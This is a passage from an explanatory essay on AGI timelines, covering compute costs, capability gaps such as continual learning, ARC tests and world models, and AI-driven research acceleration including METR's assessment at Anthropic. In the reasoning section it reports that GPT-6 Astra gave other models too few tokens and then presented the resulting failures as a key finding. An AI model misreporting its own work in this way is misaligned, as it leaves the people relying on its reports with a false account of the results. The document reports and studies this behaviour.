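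These costs assume that the chips work at full speed, but Dan Fu says inference often runs at less than 10% of that. Even at 10%, Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would require ten chips and cost $27 an hour, which is slightly too much.

Memory is another problem, as Carlsmith warns. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have room for all the synapses in his brain simulation, so he had the computer regenerate them at every time step. The memory requirement matters less if an AI company runs many copies of the same program, because the copies can share one stored version. If 1,250 copies run on 1,250 chips, each copy still costs only one chip's rent. But this wouldn't work if every copy had to store separately what it had learned.

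Chip rents have been rising recently. The price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links the rise to a surge in demand for AI models, including Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Newer chips are not much cheaper for the same amount of computation. A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, according to a Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Since a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, its price works out to $2.70 an hour for each 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023.

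So hardware has not brought human-level work any closer to $25 an hour since they wrote, at least at market prices. Those prices partly reflect a shortage of chips rather than the cost of making them. If one chip could do a $25-an-hour job, companies would be willing to pay nearly $25 an hour to rent it, and rents could stay high until chipmakers caught up with demand.

### How Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 16%

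Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, assuming that the earlier steps in their list succeed. They based this figure on two tables of probabilities. One covers how much compute an early AGI might need compared with the brain. According to Sanders, it could need anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second in total. The other covers how much cheaper compute might become. Each combination of the two has an hourly cost and a probability, and the probabilities of the combinations that cost less than $25 add up to about 16%.

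If compute becomes a hundred times cheaper, for example, an AI that needs as much compute as the brain would cost between $2,500 and $25,000 an hour, depending on which end of their brain estimate is right. To cost less than $25 an hour, it would have to use a hundredth to a thousandth as much compute. Christiano understood them to give about a 20% chance that AI could use a thousandth of the compute the brain needs. The 16% therefore depends heavily on how efficient software will be, even though it looks like a forecast about hardware.

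Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the chance, making it 26–36%. Carlsmith's central figure is at least five orders of magnitude lower. On that figure, an AI that needed as much compute as the brain would already cost well under $25 at full speed, and this step would probably be more likely than not. But even certainty about this step would raise the final probability only from 0.4% to 2.5%.

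### What present systems use

We can calculate the computing power needed for work that AI already does without starting from the brain. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 billion FLOP to write a token. A B200 chip running it for a single user can write about 57 tokens a second, dozens of times as fast as a good typist. At that speed, the model uses about 8 × 10¹² FLOP per second, less than a ten-millionth of the lower figure for the brain in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay. Even if the user pays for the whole chip, the cost is $6.75 an hour.

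The leading models are larger, and their developers don't usually publish the size. Suppose one of them needs a full rack of 72 B200s and serves 100 agents at once. The rack costs $486 an hour, or about $5 an hour per agent, and each agent's share is at most 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person paid $25 an hour costs $200 for an eight-hour day. For $200, a company could run one agent for about 41 hours, or have 41 agents each try the task for an hour. Customers pay more than the cost of compute, since developers also have to cover research and profit, and somebody may have to check the result. But compute alone would make AI more expensive than the person only if the agent were very slow or had to start over many times.

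Genewein and colleagues give the example of a large job in which an AI translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. If the job had used the whole rack for two weeks, it would have cost about $163,000. A programmer translating 100 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, which would cost $125,000 at $25 an hour and $500,000 at $100. So the costs are comparable even on a deliberately high estimate of the compute, and the AI would have been much cheaper if the job took a tenth of the rack.

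### How fast the price has fallen

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, despite the rise in rents. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from GPT-4. By August 2024 it charged $10 for a million from GPT-4o, which was better at most tasks, so the price fell about 3.5-fold a year. The price of input tokens fell faster, from $30 to $2.50 per million, or almost sixfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, which is close to both rates.

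This trend makes the $25 threshold less of an obstacle even if the high estimate of the brain's computing power is right. If the cost started at $274,000 an hour and fell fourfold each year, it would drop below $25 in 2033. Starting from $2.74 million, it would take until 2035. If chip rents stayed the same and better algorithms alone cut the cost threefold a year, the dates would be 2035 and 2037, still well before 2043. The calculation assumes that the recent pace lasts for another decade, which is not guaranteed. It also assumes that an AI able to do the work exists.

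The cost of the best available work has not fallen in the same way, because developers spend much of the savings on longer reasoning. This is not a problem for the threshold as long as the extra reasoning lets the model do more valuable work.

### Tasks that AI still does badly

AI can program and write cheaply, but this doesn't prove that every human skill will be cheap, because the tasks AI learned first may be the ones that need the least compute. People do arithmetic so inefficiently that a pocket calculator beats them, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement. Carlsmith reports that Christiano expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. For such a task, the brain's compute would be close to the minimum needed. If the high estimate of the brain's compute were also right, an AI that did the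 task would be far too expensive today.

An AI's failure at a task is weak evidence that the task requires enormous amounts of compute. Leading models could solve math problems that defeat most adults and still miscount the objects in a picture, which a shortage of compute doesn't explain very well. A model that fails may have learned the wrong method or lacked suitable training examples.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that the software problem can remain unsolved even when the hardware is fast enough. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Simulating all the neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP per second, which a good desktop computer could do around the year 2000. Even if each neuron required the far greater amount of computation that Beniaguev and colleagues' network implies, one H100 would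 be more than 100 times as fast as necessary. Yet when Carlsmith asked a researcher on a project to simulate the worm, he said that no model captured even half of its behaviour. Biologists still lacked measurements of how its neurons work, which more computing power would not have provided.

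## The abilities that present software is said to lack

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He doesn't say which innovations. Other sceptics name particular abilities, which makes their claims easier to test.

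In early 2025 most AI researchers seem to have agreed with Newport about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 of them for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about scaling alone. Genewein and colleagues agree that training ever larger models to predict text would not be enough, but they point out that developers have already added longer reasoning, the use of tools, and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. AGI could therefore be close even if the 76% were right about scaling.

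### Learning on the job

A language model doesn't learn to make far fewer mistakes over six months of work, as a good employee does, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends. It can use the current conversation, and agents can keep notes for later sessions, but reading about a mistake is a poor substitute for practice. In a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil home at the first wrong note and giving the next pupil written instructions.

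One remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but a network that learns something new tends to lose what it knew before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network first to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it soon forgot how to add 1. Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but doing that separately for every customer would be expensive, and each customer would need a separate copy of the parameters.

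A fair test of continual learning would put an AI in an unfamiliar job for six months without retraining by its developer. The AI would pass if its error rate fell as a person's would and its other skills stayed intact. Genewein and colleagues call continual learning a large open problem, but say many researchers are trying to solve it within the present approach.

This gap may matter less than it seems. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Whatever a new model has learned reaches every user on the same day, whereas a hospital can't copy its best surgeon's experience into its other surgeons. However, a new general model won't know private facts, such as which of a firm's customers always pay late.

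### Learning from few examples

By the age of 13, a child has heard roughly 100 million words at most. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. A model that learns so little from each sentence may do badly at anything that rarely appears in its training data.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, a program with enough practice can be very good at something without being intelligent. He built a test called ARC from puzzles that people can solve after seeing about three examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles.

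The third version of the test, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March, uses games instead. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to work out what counts as winning by trying things, then use what it has learned on harder levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and draw only on "core knowledge" that people acquire very early, such as the notion of an object. The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success, so blind trial and error gets a low score.

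When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve all of the games and leading AI models scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. An earlier OpenAI model needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best human player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this depended too much on luck, because one early choice could decide a level.

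Some of the gain may come from practice at this kind of game. Developers can't practice on most of the games because ARC Prize has made only 25 public, according to The Decoder. But they can build thousands of similar ones. A model can also do well on one version of the test and fail the next. For example, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third.

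AI can now learn an unfamiliar game from little experience. The objection that it needs a vast amount of training data still stands, because a model that masters a game in a few hundred moves was first trained on trillions of words. People may have had a long preparation too, if evolution counts.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, thinks AI needs a *world model*, an internal picture of how physical things behave and how its own actions would change them. For example, a person knows without trying that pulling out the bottom plate will bring down a stack of plates. According to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026), LeCun argues that language models are limited, especially as a basis for systems that must work reliably in the real world.

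One of his reasons is that the largest models learn from less data than a young child does. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train those models. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn how objects behave.

To test for a world model, researchers could show a system an unfamiliar scene, ask it what would happen if they moved one of the objects, and then move the object to check the answer. In a harder test, the system would have to plan a robot's movements in a room it had never seen. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta, did a simple version of this in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it planned the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were new to it. The arms succeeded in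 picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65–80% of the time.

This supports LeCun's view that world models are useful, but it gives little reason to expect a long wait. He and others are already building the different kind of model he says developers need. Newport stresses that AI is more than language models, and that the systems that master games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with them. Superintelligence could therefore come from another kind of AI, even if the objections to language models are right.

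### Reasoning without slips

In 1998 Gary Marcus illustrated his concern with a tiny network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied every digit correctly except the last, which it changed to 0. The network had learned a pattern that held only for its examples, where a child would have learned to repeat the number.

Apple researchers reported a similar failure by much larger models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The same method works for any number of discs, but the models' accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. Critics replied that ten discs require at least 1,023 moves, so writing them all out mostly tests whether a model can sustain a long output.

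LeCun has expressed the worry about long chains of reasoning as a formula. If a model makes a mistake with probability e at each step and can never recover, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e)ⁿ. Even very rare mistakes would therefore ruin a long enough chain, by the same arithmetic used to calculate the yield of a chip.

A fab can correct some of its errors before they do harm, and so can an AI that has a way to check its work. In mathematics, a program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every line follows from what came before. Suppose a model proves an intermediate result in only one of every hundred attempts. After 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of having produced at least one valid proof, and the checker will identify it.

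AI has produced chains of reasoning far longer than LeCun's formula would seem to allow. The first computer-checked version of the Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a table with n rows in about n³ steps. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

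On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself, as a globe's rotation does with its axis. Claude constructed a transformation that does not, and a formal version of the argument passed computer checks.

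These proofs refute the claim that neural networks can't take part in long, exact reasoning. They are weaker evidence about how reliable a model is without a checker. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A good test of unaided reliability would use a field such as tax advice, where no program can certify the answer. Researchers could lengthen the cases and see whether the error rate per step stays the same.

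### Forming new concepts

People had to invent the concepts of force, energy and the gene before they could write about them. Genewein and colleagues discuss their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an *abstraction barrier*. Because models learn mostly from human writing, they may only be able to recombine existing concepts, not form new ones from raw observation.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

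That test is very hard. Nobody who lived before Newton discovered relativity either, and physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements to do it. A fairer test would train a model only on text from before 1905, give it the measurements physicists had at the time, and see whether it found special relativity or something equally good.

The mathematical results are only partial evidence here. A proof of an old conjecture can require new concepts, but logic alone is enough to check them, while a new concept in biology has to fit experimental results. The ARC games are closer to biology in one respect, because the player has to work out how things behave by watching them. But human designers built those games from ideas that people find natural.

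Genewein and colleagues don't think the barrier would rule out superintelligence. Even if each AI stayed near human level, a large group of them might do much better than any organisation of people. The barrier would make progress depend on experiments, and extra chips can't make a cell divide faster. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in some sciences, but how strong a reason it is depends on how much AI can learn from experiments people have already done.

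### Judgement in open-ended work

Much professional work has no single correct answer. A researcher has to choose a question worth asking, and a designer has to decide what to leave out. Hong and colleagues tested six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would still have needed revision. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but produced a cluttered graph, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple one.

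In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did.

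A model that averages 82% can still fail nearly every task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 less than 2% of the time. If the chance were 97%, it would meet them all more than half the time, so the share of finished tasks can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. This has already happened with one task at Epoch AI, making basic charts. In February, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to have AI do his job there, it failed at every task. Fable 5.1 later produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch AI took that task out of the test and partly automated it.

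METR finds the same unevenness. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon for software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though this was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she already considered her guess much too conservative. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

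METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in November, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers a program can check.

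Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this difference. A proof checker can score thousands of attempts quickly, but a research group may need years to find out whether it chose a good question. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. It warned that harder-to-check work may not have benefited as much.

Developers could use AI to grade open-ended work and then train on the grades, but this only works if the grader can recognise good work. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This finding and the poor scores on philosophical arguments are the best evidence that AI will take longer to develop good judgement than mathematical ability. Developers can also pay experts to grade the work, which is slow and expensive but possible.

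### Physical skill

A robot needs to see, balance and control its grip while the objects around it move. The internet has plenty of text but very few recordings of the forces in a human hand, and a robot that learns by trial and error breaks things. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a good test of whether a robot has these skills, in which it must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

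AI can already do some physical work in places prepared for it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and 96% is not enough for most factories. At that rate, a robot handling one part every 30 seconds would make about 38 mistakes in an eight-hour shift.

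General-purpose language models do worse, though they face a wider range of tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, a sample so small that its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 71%. The two results are not directly comparable, since the specialised models did one kind of job on a real production line, while the general model was tested in a simulation. But 61% would be surprising if language models had learned nothing about how the physical world works, so this result also counts somewhat against LeCun.

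Superintelligence doesn't require physical skill, because its definition covers only cognitive tasks. Physical skill matters much more for transformative AGI, which also has to do manual work. A superintelligence without good robots could still design an experiment or a chip factory, but it would need people to run the experiment or build the factory.

### How long earlier gaps lasted

Even if all these gaps exist, that alone doesn't show that closing them will take decades. Earlier gaps may offer a reason to think so, since some did last that long. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was only a few years away. They kept saying so for decades, and Bill Gates repeatedly made similar predictions. Achieving it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

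People have also overestimated how long AI would take to gain some abilities. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In 2021 forecasters expected the best AI to solve 52% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2025, but Google's Minerva had already solved 50% in June 2022.

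| Gap | Counting from | Roughly closed | Wait | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural spoken conversation | 1990s | 2020s | about 30 years | a completely different technology |
| Beating the best Go players | 1997 | 2016 | 19 years | neural networks combined with search |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 2011 | 2019 | 8 years | larger models and more text |
| First ARC test | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years | training models to reason, and more inference |
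| Second ARC test | March 2025 | early 2026 | about 1 year | better reasoning models, and programs that run them in loops |
| Third ARC test | March 2026 | October 2026 | 7 months | newer general-purpose models |

The pronoun test consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Marcus and other researchers later acknowledged that AI had beaten this test, but argued that it had done so without acquiring much common sense. A system can pass a test before it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and this may also have happened with some of the ARC tests.

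Some of these gaps were closed by new ideas and others by scale, though the two are often hard to separate. The neural networks behind today's speech systems go back to the 1980s, when computers were far too slow to make them work well. Part of the thirty-year delay was therefore due to hardware, and that part would be shorter now. New ideas also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later. Genewein and colleagues add that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

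The table includes only abilities that were fairly easy to measure, so it is not a fair sample of all gaps. Developers could see whether a change helped, and in most cases they could train directly on a score. Progress in continual learning and judgement can't be measured as quickly, so these abilities could take longer than the recent ARC tests did. Easy measurement doesn't guarantee fast progress either, since speech recognition took decades even though its error rates were easy to measure.

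For open-ended work, we can at least estimate the size of the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on METR's original tasks doubled every four months. If horizons in real work did the same, a 33-fold increase would take about 20 months. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that kind of forecast implied. If it doubled only once a year, it would take about five years to reach the level that benchmarks already suggest. That level is still well below superintelligence, but progress on open-ended work would have to become far slower than even this for the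 wait to last decades.

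## Whether AI can supply the missing advances itself

Most arguments that superintelligence is far off assume that people will keep doing the research. If people would need thirty years to close the remaining gaps, but AI triples the pace, the wait is ten years. Someone who correctly judges which abilities are missing and how hard the engineering is can therefore still get the date wrong by decades.

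The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine. He called the result an *intelligence explosion*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. AI can shorten the wait for the missing advances long before then by doing part of the research.

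### Three feedback loops

The fastest feedback loop is in software. AI finds a better algorithm, which lets existing chips run more or better AI, and the improved AI looks for the next algorithm. This requires no manufacturing, so one cycle can take just months, or less for a small improvement.

AI can also design better chips. Even if it finished a design overnight, a fab would need about five months to turn wafers into finished chips, which would then have to be installed in a data centre. Each new generation of chips therefore takes at least half a year, and usually closer to two years.

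The slowest way AI could speed up its own development is by helping toolmakers and chipmakers expand. A chipmaking tool ordered today takes about 18 months to arrive, and a new factory building takes longer. If this were the only way, AI would do little before the 2030s to shorten the wait, so the dispute is mostly about software.

### A model of the software loop

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

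To see why, suppose the research done so far equals one year of work at the current pace. Doubling that total takes 12 months. If r is 1.3, the software is then 2^1.3, or about 2.5, times as efficient, so the laboratory does research 2.5 times as fast. The second doubling would take two years at the original pace, but now takes 9.7 months. If r is 0.7, the first doubling makes the software only 1.6 times as efficient, and the second takes 14.8 months.

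| Round | Work to do, in years at the original pace | Time if r = 1.3 | Efficiency afterwards | Time if r = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 2.5-fold | 12 months | 1.6-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 9.7 months | 6.1-fold | 14.8 months | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 4 | 7.9 months | 14.9-fold | 18.2 months | 4.3-fold |

A hundredfold gain would take about three and a half years if r is 1.3 and about 27 years if r is 0.7, so the estimate depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured well. The 27-year figure is not a forecast, because the model leaves out the chips companies keep buying and the people they keep hiring.

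With r at 1.3, the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 64 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He shows that it could happen only if the *generation time*, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, shrank towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve generations a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential. For example, if the rate of improvement were A × log A, where A is the AI's capability, growth would keep accelerating but never become infinite.

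Ord also points out that models of this kind describe AI becoming more efficient, not more intelligent. A hundredfold gain in efficiency gives the laboratory a hundred times as many automated researchers of the same ability. Since these researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent when that is more useful, he considers the model something of a lower bound.

### Delays, ceilings and hardware

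Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. Suppose a is 2 and σ is 1, but overloaded human reviewers let only 40% of the benefit through. R is then 0.8, so each improvement leads to a smaller one, even though the AI is good at research.

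In this model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore does not prove that the loop is self-sustaining, and the loop can pass the threshold before anybody notices faster progress. The time between one AI system and its successor also limits the speed. If R is 1.3 and each cycle takes six months, an initial gain can grow by at most about 30% every six months, no matter how much research the laboratory does.

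The loop can also weaken as AI advances. Burtsev illustrates this on a scale where 0 is today's AI and 1 is the limit of the present research approach, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He assumes σ is 2 ÷ (1 − x) at level x. If χ × a stayed at 4, R would fall from 2 today to 1 at AGI and 0.4 at superintelligence. The loop would then stop amplifying progress at AGI, unless somebody found a new approach with a higher limit. These numbers are made up, but they show how a real feedback loop could stop amplifying progress before AI reaches superintelligence.

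Several laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none of them would alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, which copies some of the ideas. Each improvement then produces a total of 1.1 further improvements across the two laboratories, which is above the threshold of 1, but only 0.7 within its own laboratory.

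Hardware is a separate constraint, because a capability is out of reach if it requires more compute than exists. A superintelligence that took 10³⁰ FLOP to train couldn't be built today, however good its designers were, because training it would take more than five times the compute that all the world's AI chips could supply in 100 days at 40% of full speed. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, better algorithms alone would close that gap in about a year and a half.

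### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most detailed evidence about a real feedback loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

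METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

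The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the released models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without its help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might come soon.

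Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The published figures mostly cover well-defined tasks, the kind at which AI has improved fastest, so they may exaggerate how much AI has sped up progress in judgement and other skills that are harder to score.

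In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and only algorithms have sped up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. She uses a range of two to three times.

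Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, but Cotra stresses that her own figure is very uncertain.

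Other evidence points to a smaller gain. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic engineers added eight times as much code per person per day as in earlier years, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From this figure, Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Earlier in 2026, the safety research group Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely. It defined a fourfold gain as AI being as useful as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour.

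Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. In his model, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. To triple progress without extra compute, a company needs 7.4 times as much labour. If it also triples its experiment compute, it needs only three times as much. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can use more compute for experiments without using more to train its main models.

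The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration might just be the same gain from reasoning, arriving later.

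This would explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes other developers. It would also make the acceleration less of a reason to expect further acceleration, since a company can only adopt reasoning training once. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason for the faster pace now. Its reasons are redacted, so for now the choice between these explanations depends heavily on how much one trusts METR's judgement.

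### Can research outrun its experiments?

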